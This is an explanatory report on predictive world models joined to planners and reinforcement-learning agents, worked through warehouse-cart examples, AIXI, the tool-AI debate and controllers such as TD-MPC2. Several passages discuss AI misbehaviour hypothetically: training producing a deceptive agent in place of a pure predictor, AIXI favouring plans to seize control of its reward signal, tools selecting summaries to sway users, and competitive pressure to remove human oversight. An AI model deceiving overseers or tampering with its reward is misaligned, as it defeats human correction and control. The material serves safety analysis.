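# Predictive world models inside planning and reinforcement-learning agents

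## Predictors, rewards and planners: the parts and the question

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next in an environment, such as the next frame from a camera, the position of a robot arm a tenth of a second from now, or the temperature of a furnace after someone opens a valve. Most world models take a possible action as part of their input, so engineers can compare what would follow if a robot turned left with what would follow if it turned right. The world model does not choose the action. Designers of robots, vehicles, industrial controllers and some military systems usually join it to a second part that does, which may be a planner or a policy. A planner compares action sequences by their predicted reward and picks the best it finds. A policy is a rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that maps the present situation straight to an action. The reward is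 a number that a rule called the reward function assigns to each step or outcome, and designers use this rule to set what the whole system works to increase.

The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working mental models of the physical world and try out actions on them before acting. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 and 1991 let a learning machine build a model from its own experience and then practise on that model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the term through both, and acknowledges that researchers still do not agree on what a world model is or what it should predict.

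One part of that disagreement bears on safety. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, defines a world model as three learned things together: the dynamics of the environment, the reward, and the range of tasks that come up. A world model in that sense already contains an estimate of what somebody wants done, and calling it goal-free would be odd. The narrower usage is cleaner. The world model, or predictor, outputs the next state or observation, and the reward function counts as a separate part even where one network computes both. (Predicting that an outcome would score 10 is in any case different from trying to bring the outcome about.)

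### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system uses a reward signal to improve its choices. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t, which includes everything about it that affects what happens next. The system takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. This rule is the transition model, and a world model is a learned approximation to it. Writing the probability this way assumes that the present state includes everything from the past that still matters. For example, a cart's state must include its speed as well as its position, because a parked cart and a moving one at the same spot have different futures.

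Robots rarely have access to the full state. They get an incomplete observation $o_t$, such as a camera frame or a set of pressure readings, so the system has to infer an internal state from its history of observations and actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such systems fail, writes this step as $z_t = e_\theta(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history and $e_\theta$ is a learned encoder. The predictor then works forward from $z_t$, which may not match the world. In the survey's example, a robot approaches an obstacle that is hidden from view. If the internal state has lost the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may select it. Two histories can also, according to the survey, be interchangeable for predicting reward and still differ in a fact that the system needs to choose safely.

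The reward at step $t$ is a single number, $r_t$. A system that maximized only the next reward would be short-sighted, so designers have it maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of future steps over which the system counts reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one; with $\gamma = 0.99$, it counts about 90% as much. For tasks with no natural end, $H$ is infinite, and a $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the sum finite. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

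Chance enters through the environment and sometimes through the policy as well, so the quantity to maximize is an average. The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the expected return from that state when $\pi$ chooses the actions:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right]$$

In practice a system works with a value function, a learned estimate of this number. A state's value can be very different from its immediate reward. A robot may receive no reward at its charging station, yet the station has a high value because a charged robot goes on to collect a lot of reward elsewhere.

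### A cart and two routes

Suppose a cart in a warehouse must reach a dock. Its designers write a reward function that pays 10 for arrival and charges 1 for every step. There are two routes. The short one crosses a wet stretch of floor, and the predictor's output for it is 2 steps and a 0.9 probability of arrival. The long one stays dry, and for that the output is 4 steps and a probability of 0.99. Leave out discounting (so $\gamma = 1$) and let the cart pay for its steps whether or not it arrives. The expected returns are then

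$$\text{short, wet: } 0.9 \times 10 - 2 = 7 \qquad\qquad \text{long, dry: } 0.99 \times 10 - 4 = 5.9$$

and the planner takes the short route. About one trip in ten will fail. The predictor has that right, but under this reward function a failed trip costs only the missing 10 and the steps already spent. A cart lying on its side in a puddle scores the same as one that merely stopped short.

Now the designers add a cost of 50 for failing to arrive:

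$$\text{short, wet: } 0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 - 2 = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{long, dry: } 0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 50 - 4 = 5.4$$

The planner switches to the long route, although its predictions have not changed. With a failure penalty of $C$, the short route through the water is worth $7 - 0.1C$ and the long route around it is worth $5.9 - 0.01C$, so the planner prefers the long route once $C$ exceeds about 12.2. A designer who set the penalty at 10 points instead of 15 would therefore send the cart through the water.

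The planning horizon can also change the choice. Under the first reward function, if the planner looks only three steps ahead, the short, wet route still totals 7, but the long, dry route totals −3 because it includes three step penalties and no arrival. The planner would then prefer the wet route even if the predicted chance of success on the dry route were 1.

### Forecasts and interventions

The planner could do none of this with a passive forecaster, a model that predicts what will happen next from what has happened so far, without taking an action as input. A weather forecast is a familiar example. A passive forecaster in the warehouse might accurately predict that the cart will be at the dock in two minutes, but that wouldn't help the planner choose a route, because the prediction already includes a guess about the route. The planner needs an action-conditioned predictor, which predicts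 what would happen for each action the cart might take.

A model that takes the action as an input can still mislead a planner. Suppose it learned from the logs of human drivers who took the wet route only on days when the floor was barely damp. The logs would show a high success rate on that route, which would be correct for those drivers on those days but too high for a cart that a planner sends through on any day. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) expresses this distinction in the notation of causal inference. The probability of an outcome given that somebody was seen to take action $a$, written $P(Y \mid A = a)$, can differ from $P(Y \mid \operatorname{do}(A = a))$, its probability when the system itself sets the action. Planning needs the second, but a model fitted to logs learns the first unless the data or a further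 assumption lets it recover the second. The Shanghai team likewise holds that a useful world model must predict how the environment changes under intervention, as well as which observations occur together.

Another common test of a world model is how people use it. The survey *World Models* (2026) separates a world model from a generic predictor partly by whether it can run on its own output for many steps, producing a rollout (a sequence of predicted future states), and partly by whether its predictions feed into decisions. By the second criterion, connecting a planner to a mere predictor could make it a world model without changing its weights. Calling a model "goal-free" therefore describes only that component and doesn't tell us what the rest of the system does.

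### Learning with and without a model

In model-free reinforcement learning, a system learns to act without a predictor. It tries actions in the real environment and adjusts its policy or its value estimates according to the rewards that follow. A model-free cart would drive both routes many times and end up with an average reward for each, near 7 and near 5.9. Like the planner, it would choose the wet route, but it would have no separate record of how often it failed or how long the trips took. When the designers add the penalty of 50, its averages are out of date. It has to drive the routes again, and since the cart fails on the dry route only once in a hundred trips, a good estimate of that route's new average will take hundreds of trips.

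Model-based reinforcement learning uses a world model. The model-based cart also had to learn the figures 0.9 and 0.99 from experience, but when the penalty changes, it can recalculate using the same predictions instead of learning them again. A model can also greatly reduce the real experience needed when the reward stays fixed. In a standard demonstration of Dyna, a program must find its way through a maze of 47 squares. It needs about 25 attempts to get close to the best route when it learns from real moves alone, and about three when it also makes 50 practice moves inside its model after every real one.

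This saving is the main reason to build such systems where real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. A robot, for example, runs in real time and breaks when it falls. Yang argues that in such domains a learning system should do most of its practice inside a world model and act in the real world sparingly, to collect data and check the results. An agent can use the model's predictions at different times. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, where the model helps choose each action, from background planning, where it helps improve the value estimates and so the policy. A policy trained through background planning may no longer use the model once it is deployed, but Wang and colleagues note that it can still carry the regularities and biases of the imagined experience it learned from. They also list a use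 in which the model only tests or ranks another system's behaviour.

### The question

People who are fairly relaxed about large language models tend to give two reasons. The first is that these models learn from human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a model that predicts text well comes to simulate the people and characters in it, and how later training refines one such character into the assistant that users meet. The second is that developers train these models, at least at first, to predict and not to achieve anything. Alec Harris, who is not optimistic about where the field is heading, still calls the resulting simulators "consequence-blind" in *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* (2026), because they take no account of the effects of their outputs. The first reason mostly doesn't apply to models trained on sensor data,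 because joint angles and furnace temperatures contain no human characters to imitate, though video of people may contain some. The second reason still holds for the predictor alone. But a planner chooses actions only for their predicted consequences, so once someone attaches one, the second reason may no longer hold for the system as a whole.

Does it still matter for safety that the predictor has no goals once the whole system optimizes a reward? Steven Byrnes (2026) gives reasons to think it doesn't in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Planning and reinforcement-learning algorithms exist to find actions that maximize an objective "by any means available", and Byrnes expects them to be ruthless unless their programmers go out of their way to prevent it, which Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to do. By contrast, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested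 AI Predictor* (2026), from the non-profit LawZero, bases a proposal for safe AI on the difference between honestly predicting the consequences of actions and making predictions in order to influence them.

The cart example supports both sides. The cart's behaviour depended entirely on the reward function. Adding one number to that function moved the cart from the wet floor to the dry one, and the predictor, which does not rank routes, did nothing to prevent the first choice. But because the predictor was not optimising either reward function, it gave the same one-in-ten failure rate under both. Anyone who had checked that figure before the cart set off could have foreseen the problem and changed the reward. How useful this is depends on whether the predictions stay accurate when a planner searches hard through them, and on whether anyone can read them and act in time.

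## What it means for a predictor to have no goals

People who call a predictor goal-free, or non-agentic, can mean three things. They may mean accuracy training, in which developers train the predictor with a score that rises when its predictions match events, whether or not the events were good. They may mean the absence of inner search, where nothing inside the finished network searches for outcomes by comparing ways of affecting the world and favouring some over others. Or they may mean unselected outputs, which no training process, person or other program selects for their effects.

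The three properties usually go together, but each can hold while the other two fail. A network trained only for accuracy might still contain a search for outcomes of its own, and it would then choose its outputs for their effects. A reward-trained policy can be a plain table with one action for each of a cart's thousand positions. The table contains no search, although training selected every entry for its effects. It is harder to find a case where the only property that holds is that the outputs were not selected for their effects. One example would be an estimate of how long a chess game will last, if engineers read it from an inner layer of a program that learned to win by searching for good moves and ignored the moves themselves, since nothing selected that estimate for its effects.

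Inner search is the hardest of the three to rule out, because it depends on what the weights compute. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) begin *Conditioning Predictive Models* by assuming that a large language model only predicts, choosing each output as the best prediction and never to make later predictions easier. In a later part, *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, they consider how likely training is to produce such a predictor rather than, for example, a deceptive agent. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* expects deception mainly because a deceptive network may be simpler, so training could find it without any pressure in its favour. The opposing view in that discussion, offered as a low-confidence hunch, is that under suitable conditions training yields a network that only processes its data. Neither argument is specific to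 sensor data. The worry is probably smaller for a network that maps valve positions to furnace temperatures than for one that has to model people and computers.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A weather forecasting model has all three properties. Its developers fit it to past weather, it doesn't need to search over outcomes, and people who carry umbrellas because of its forecast don't change the rain. In the survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the contrast between weather and social forecasts to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast alters the activity it predicts. Traffic forecasts can also change what they predict. If a service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and it fills up.

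Perdomo and colleagues named such predictions performative and set out a mathematical framework for them in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A performative forecast has effects, but it need not have been selected for them. It can also be accurate. Suppose a road ends up 80% full when the service forecasts 0% and 20% full when it forecasts 100%, with occupancy varying linearly in between. If $\hat{y}$ is the forecast, the outcome is $0.8 - 0.6\hat{y}$, so a forecast of 50% comes true. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an accurate forecast exists whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

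Problems arise when more than one forecast would come true. For example, depositors might read a published probability that their bank will fail this month. A forecast of 10% would be accurate if it kept them calm and one such bank in ten failed. A forecast of 99% would also be accurate if it made them rush to withdraw their money and 99 in 100 failed. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

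Accuracy training can even favour the worse one. When a forecast $p$ of a yes-or-no event is correct, its average squared error is $p(1-p)$, which comes to 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. The forecast that ruins the banks scores about nine times better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a newly published model into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

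Here $\phi$ is the model now in use, $\theta$ is its proposed replacement, $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ is the data that arise while $\phi$ is in use, and Risk is the average error. With the 10% forecast in use and the 99% forecast as the replacement, the learning term is 0.8821, because a forecast of 99% is very inaccurate for banks that fail one time in ten. The steering term is −0.8722, so the new forecast gets its low error entirely by changing what happens to the banks.

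How a developer trains and compares models determines whether it ends up with that forecast. Retraining on last month's data leaves the 10% forecast unchanged, because that forecast already fits the data it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a model performatively stable. But a company that shows each version's forecast to a different group of depositors and keeps the version with the lower error will keep the 99% forecast. The company has then selected outputs for their effects, even though it rewarded only accuracy and the network may contain no search. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) likewise finds that minimizing the error after publication can have larger side effects than using methods that ignore the shift in the data. The Scientist AI proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* excludes such selection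 by barring any training signal from the model's own deployed outputs.

### A planner's data and other people's goals

A robot's planner uses the world model's predictions to choose actions, and those actions determine which data the model receives next. If the warehouse cart's first few trips on the long dry route happen to fail, the predictor might estimate the probability of arrival there as 0.2 when the true figure is 0.99. Under the original reward function, the dry route then scores $0.2 \times 10 - 4 = -2$, so the planner sends the cart along the short wet route every time and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. When the designers add the penalty of 50 for failing to arrive, the dry route scores $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 50 - 4 = -42$ and the wet one still scores 2, so the penalty that moved the cart to the dry route in the earlier example no longer does so.

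The predictor in this loop has no goals in any of the three senses. Ordinary training takes each batch of data as given and doesn't reward a prediction for its effect on later data. The designers would be selecting for effects if they tried several versions of the predictor and kept the one with the lowest error in use. A version whose mistakes confined the cart to one empty corridor would do very well in that comparison.

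Predictors for roads, crowds or opponents also have to predict people who have goals. To predict whether a driver will cut across two lanes, a network may need to compute something close to the driver's own planning. This computation searches for outcomes the driver wants, so its target changes when the network predicts a driver with another destination. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar exception. They assume that pure predictors would never take over the world's resources to improve their predictions, "unless they are predicting an agent that would do that". This matters when engineers steer a car directly from predictions of what a skilled driver would do next, because the system then copies the driver's goals along with the skill. The copy may also be flawed. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes "auto-suggestive delusions", in which a model treats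 actions it generated itself as evidence of things the original person could see. For example, a model that has just output "brake" may continue as if there were a pedestrian.

### Agency as a property of the whole system

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. To test a system, an experimenter changes what its actions lead to, lets it learn of the change, and checks whether it acts differently. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares on an icy floor. It reaches the square it aims for 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so aiming right gets the cheese 70% of the time and aiming left 30%. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, these two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned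 of the change aims left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it stays as it is when the pipe gets wider.

A thermostat also fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves the same way. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a frozen reward-trained policy is generally not an agent either, but the training process that produced it is.

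A planner joined to a predictor passes the test more easily, because the predictor supplies up-to-date information about what each action leads to. If the warehouse staff dry one floor and flood the other, a cart whose predictor keeps learning will soon change routes without anyone retraining a policy. By this definition, adding a good goal-free predictor makes the whole system more of an agent.

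More surprisingly, the definition can count a predictor on its own as an agent. Kenton and colleagues analyse an actor-critic system, a common design in which the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor takes the action with the best prediction. The critic is scored only on accuracy, with a penalty equal to the square of the gap between predicted and actual reward. Their procedure still labels it an agent, because if the environment changed, its predictions would change to improve its score. By the same reasoning, a weather forecaster, taken together with its training process, is an agent whose only utility is accuracy. It is harmless because its forecasts cannot change the weather they are scored on.

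The actor-critic example also shows how a safety analysis can go wrong. An analyst who models the critic as the only agent will conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its environment or its reward, since the critic is only trained to match them. Kenton and colleagues reject that conclusion because the actor and critic together do try to influence both. Someone who finds no goals in a world model and doesn't examine the rest of the agent could make the same mistake.

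Kenton and colleagues' analysis of recommender systems is even closer to planning with a learned model. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed that a recommender should maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, to remove any incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this is safe depends on where the model came from. If developers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks and therefore the recommendations. The system is then influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though it uses only predicted clicks. World models are also usually fitted to records of how the world responded to actions.

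These verdicts are provisional. Kenton and colleagues note that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the analyst includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that their procedure can find an agent in one version of a causal model and none in another that is essentially the same, and it replaces the yes-or-no answer with a continuous measure. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as an open problem for mathematicians. One of its starting points is to divide an agent into a world model and a utility, a division that is exact for at least one idealized agent.

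### AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an optimal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It builds on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and trusts short programs more than long ones. The weight it gives to a string of data $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

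where $U$ is a universal computer, the sum runs over all programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program in bits. The predicted probability that the next symbol is $a$ is then $M(xa)/M(x)$, up to a normalizing factor. Suppose the data are 01010101, and that a 10-bit program prints "01" for ever while a 20-bit program prints the same eight symbols followed by nothing but ones. Going by those two programs alone, the odds are $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, that the next symbol is 0. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes this as a universal solution to all passive prediction problems, though an incomputable one.

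Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the predictor actions as an extra input and puts a planner around it. At step $t$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\underbrace{\big[\,r_t+\dots+r_m\,\big]}_{\text{goal}}\;\underbrace{\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}}_{\text{knowledge}}$$

In this formula, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the observation and reward that follow action $a_k$, and $m$ is the last step that counts. Reading from the right, each $q$ is a program that could be the environment, which takes in actions and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that fit both the history so far and one imagined future. This is Solomonoff's predictor in action-conditioned form, and it contains all of AIXI's knowledge. The square bracket adds up the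 rewards in that imagined future, and this total is AIXI's entire goal. The alternating maxima and sums are the planner, which takes the best of AIXI's possible actions and a weighted average over the environment's possible responses, a calculation known as expectimax. AIXI carries out the first action, receives a new observation and reward, and repeats the calculation.

Putting a minus sign in front of the bracketed sum of rewards in AIXI's formula produces an agent that seeks as little reward as possible but has exactly the same knowledge. The knowledge term does not favour high rewards, because it treats rewards only as symbols to predict. Some of its programs may simulate goal-seeking creatures, as a road model simulates drivers, but each program's weight depends only on its length and its fit to the data. The predictor is therefore about as free of goals as a predictor can be, and Hutter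 argues that the agent built around it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. The bracket counts rewards as they arrive at AIXI's input, so a plan to seize control of the reward signal can score higher than a plan to earn the reward as intended.

Nobody can run AIXI, and even Hutter's bounded version, limited to programs of length $l$ and running time $t$, needs computing time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. Practical systems use learned networks instead, and some of them, such as DeepMind's MuZero, separate knowledge from goals less cleanly than AIXI does.

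### The dispute over tool AI

If the danger lies in joining a predictor to something that acts, one remedy is to leave out the part that acts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, a critique of a research non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The relevant part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, contrasts an agent with a tool. Both calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores routes and shows the best one but leaves the decision to the driver.

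The argument needs four premises:

- Programmers can separate calculating an action from executing it. Karnofsky finds this true of nearly all existing software and, with less confidence, expects it of intelligence in general.
- A program that only calculates and displays has no instruction to maximize anything in the world, and so no reason to deceive its user.
- Tools would be useful enough to matter, perhaps even for working out how to build safe agents.
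- People will be content to use them.

Karnofsky's tool is more than a predictor in this report's terms, because it has a reward function and a planner as well as a world model. It lacks only the connection that would let it carry out its plans. A cart in tool mode would display "short route, expected return 7" and wait for someone to approve the route. The safety of this arrangement depends on the display and on the person who reads it.

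Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, attacked the second premise at this point. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, and a tool that proposed a DNA sequence to cure a disease might be relying on chemistry that no human could check. So the program needs some criterion for choosing a summary. If the criterion is how well the user ends up understanding the plan, or how satisfied the user is, then the program selects its outputs for their effects on a person and loses the property that made it a tool. Yudkowsky also doubted that the calculating step is as harmless as it sounds. No planner can score every possible action, so which plans it finds depends on how it searches, and a powerful search is difficult to design safely even if the program only displays the results. However, in the comments on Karnofsky's post, Yudkowsky would not entirely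 deny that tools might be safer.

The reply is persuasive for plans that nobody can check, but less so for the cart or Google Maps, where a map and a few numbers are an adequate summary. It does little to weaken Karnofsky's first premise.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* disputes the last two premises. Its economic argument is about speed and cost. If a human reviewer accounts for half the delay in each decision of a trading system, then no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast, and a competitor without the reviewer will win. Reviewers also lose their value as the software improves. Branwen writes that in chess tournaments where people played with computer help, victories from about 2007 increasingly came from mistakes by the opposing human. Yudkowsky had made the related observation that most ordinary software never asks permission.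 A car, for example, adjusts its fuel mix without consulting the driver.

Branwen also argues that agents will be better at predicting than tools. A system that can choose which data to collect and how long to compute learns more from the same effort than one that can't. And since an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, it should never do worse than a tool. Branwen limits this last claim to agents with enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. Even then, the conclusion is only about ability, not safety. Branwen adds that tools such as Google Maps also affect the world, through the drivers who follow them, and can make traffic worse by sending each driver the quickest way.

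Karnofsky anticipated the competitive argument in his 2012 post. He answered that a programmer who launches an agent to get ahead of rivals is ignoring ordinary caution and wouldn't stop to apply a theory of safe agents either, so the remedy would be security measures to prevent the launch. This supports his claim that tools are safer, but not his prediction that people will choose them, and Branwen has been closer to right about that so far. *Math for AI safety* describes AI systems as becoming able to pursue goals independently. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) grants that developers could in theory separate high capability from agency, but lists the pressure to reduce human oversight as a significant driver towards autonomy.

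In robotics and industrial control, whether a person approves actions before they are carried out often depends on timing. A dispatcher can approve a cart's route before it leaves, and a plant engineer can approve a production schedule for the coming week. Nobody can approve each command that keeps a walking robot upright, because a new one is due every few hundredths of a second.

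## Searching for actions at run time: model-predictive control with a learned model

A program that has to choose a robot's commands without human approval can search through a predictor's outputs at the moment of decision. Engineers call this model-predictive control. The controller repeats these steps for as long as the machine runs:

1. An encoder turns the latest camera frame or sensor readings into an internal state $z_t$.
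2. The planner proposes a batch of action sequences, each $H$ steps long.
3. The predictor rolls each sequence forward. It takes $z_t$ and the first action and outputs the next state, then takes that state and the second action, and so on.
4. A scoring formula gives each predicted future a number.
5. The planner picks the sequence with the best score, or averages the best few.
6. The machine carries out the first action of the plan.
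7. New sensor readings arrive, and the controller returns to step 1. It may keep the unused part of the old plan as a starting guess.

The predictor does all its work in step 3. In the simplest designs the goal enters only in step 4.

### The cross-entropy method

Proposing good sequences in step 2 is difficult because there are so many. If a robot arm's action consists of seven numbers with ten settings each, there are 10 million possible actions and $10^{21}$ plans of three steps. A common solution is the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein published in 1997. It starts from a bell curve over possible actions, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and repeats four operations:

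- Draw $N$ actions at random from the bell curve.
- Run the predictor on each and score the result.
- Keep the $k$ actions with the best scores.
- Set $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to the mean and standard deviation of those $k$ actions.

After a fixed number of rounds, the method returns $\mu$. For longer plans, it keeps a separate mean and standard deviation for every number in every action.

Suppose a single push must make the warehouse cart roll to a mark 2.5 metres away. A push that gives the cart a speed of $v$ metres per second makes it roll $v^2/2$ metres, and the predictor has learned this correctly. The planner doesn't have the formula and can only run the predictor on one speed at a time. It starts with a mean of $\mu = 1$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1$, draws six speeds per round and keeps the best two.

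| Round 1: speed (m/s) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted roll (m) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 2.88 | 3.92 |
| Distance from mark (m) | 2.48 | 2.32 | 1.78 | 1.22 | 0.38 | 1.42 |

The best two speeds are 2.4 and 1.6, so the new mean is 2.0 and the new standard deviation is 0.4.

| Round 2: speed (m/s) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
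| Predicted roll (m) | 0.98 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.42 | 2.88 | 3.92 |
| Distance from mark (m) | 1.52 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 1.42 |

Now 2.2 and 2.4 are best, so the mean moves to 2.3 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1. A push at 2.3 would stop the cart within 15 centimetres of the mark, and the ideal speed is about 2.24. The method uses only the predictor's outputs, so it works with any model that takes an action and returns a prediction. But it cannot distinguish a good action from one that scores well because the predictor is wrong about it.

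### Why the controller replans

If a machine carried out a long plan without new observations, the predictor's errors would add up. Suppose the cart covers only 90% of the distance the predictor gives for any push. The planner picks a push for 2.5 metres, and the cart stops after 2.25. The camera shows a gap of 25 centimetres. The next push leaves 2.5 centimetres, and a third leaves 2.5 millimetres. The gap shrinks because the planner plans each push from the observed position instead of the predicted one, even though the predictor itself doesn't improve.

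This works only for errors the machine survives. If the mark lay at the edge of a loading bay and the cart rolled 10% too far, the first push would send it 25 centimetres over.

Replanning also doesn't correct errors within a single plan, where the tenth predicted state depends on nine earlier predictions. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) report in *V-JEPA 2* that their model's predictions get less accurate as rollouts get longer, while the number of possible plans grows exponentially. Designers therefore tend to keep the horizon short, but the planner can then miss a reward just beyond it, as happened with the cart's dry route.

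### From PETS to TD-MPC2

PETS, by Kurtland Chua and colleagues (2018), planned with an ensemble, a group of predictors whose disagreement measures uncertainty. PlaNet, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues (2019), planned from camera images. Predicting every pixel for every candidate plan would have been slow, so PlaNet compressed each image into a small internal state and predicted how that state would change. Wang and colleagues credit this compression with making image input practical for planning at run time.

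The third system dealt with the short horizon. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, add a learned value function to the end of each plan, as their earlier TD-MPC had done. With $t$ as the present step, the planner's score for a sequence is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_{t+h}, a_{t+h}) \;+\; \gamma^H Q(z_{t+H}, a_{t+H})$$

where $R$ is a learned estimate of the reward for one step and $Q$ is a learned estimate of all the reward from the end of the plan onwards. Three steps along the cart's dry route total −3, but a cart with one step left can expect $0.99 \times 10 - 1 = 8.9$ more. With an accurate $Q$, the three-step plan scores $-3 + 8.9 = 5.9$, the same as the full four-step calculation. The wet route still wins at 7 under the original reward function, but it no longer wins because of the horizon.

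TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead. For each decision, it scores 512 action sequences in each of six rounds, which takes about 9,000 predicted steps. Its search method is closely related to the cross-entropy method, but gives better samples more weight when updating the mean. A small policy network supplies 24 of the 512 sequences.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks, using the same settings for all of them, and it did better overall than the leading methods they compared it with. In a task of picking up any of 74 household objects, it succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the other methods failed to learn the task with the same amount of experience. A single network with 317 million parameters learned 80 tasks at once and scored 70.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 16.0 for a network with 1 million. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks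 TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based systems for continuous control, though it lists reliability in deployment as an open problem.

### V-JEPA 2-AC: planning towards a picture

TD-MPC2 learns from rewards. V-JEPA 2-AC, which Assran and colleagues built at Meta, learns without any. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design that predicts a learned summary of the missing part of a scene instead of its pixels.)

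Its training had two stages. In the first, the team hid patches of each clip in more than a million hours of internet video and trained a network to predict the encoder's representation of the hidden patches. This data contains no record of actions, so the resulting model could not condition its predictions on them.

In the second stage they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people remotely operate a Franka arm. For each frame, the predictor received the arm's position and the next movement of its gripper and learned to predict the encoder's output for the following frame. They used no rewards or task descriptions and included failed attempts without marking them as failures.

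To give the arm a job, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns the photograph into features $z_g$, and the planner uses the cross-entropy method to find the actions that minimize

$$\lVert \hat z_{t+H} - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $\hat z_{t+H}$ is the predicted state at the end of the plan and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of features.

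Assran and colleagues ran the system on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the Droid data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates human operators, and with Cosmos, a video-generating model that they used with the same kind of planner. Each figure for a single laboratory comes from ten trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Cosmos, lab 2 |
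|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% | 60% | – |
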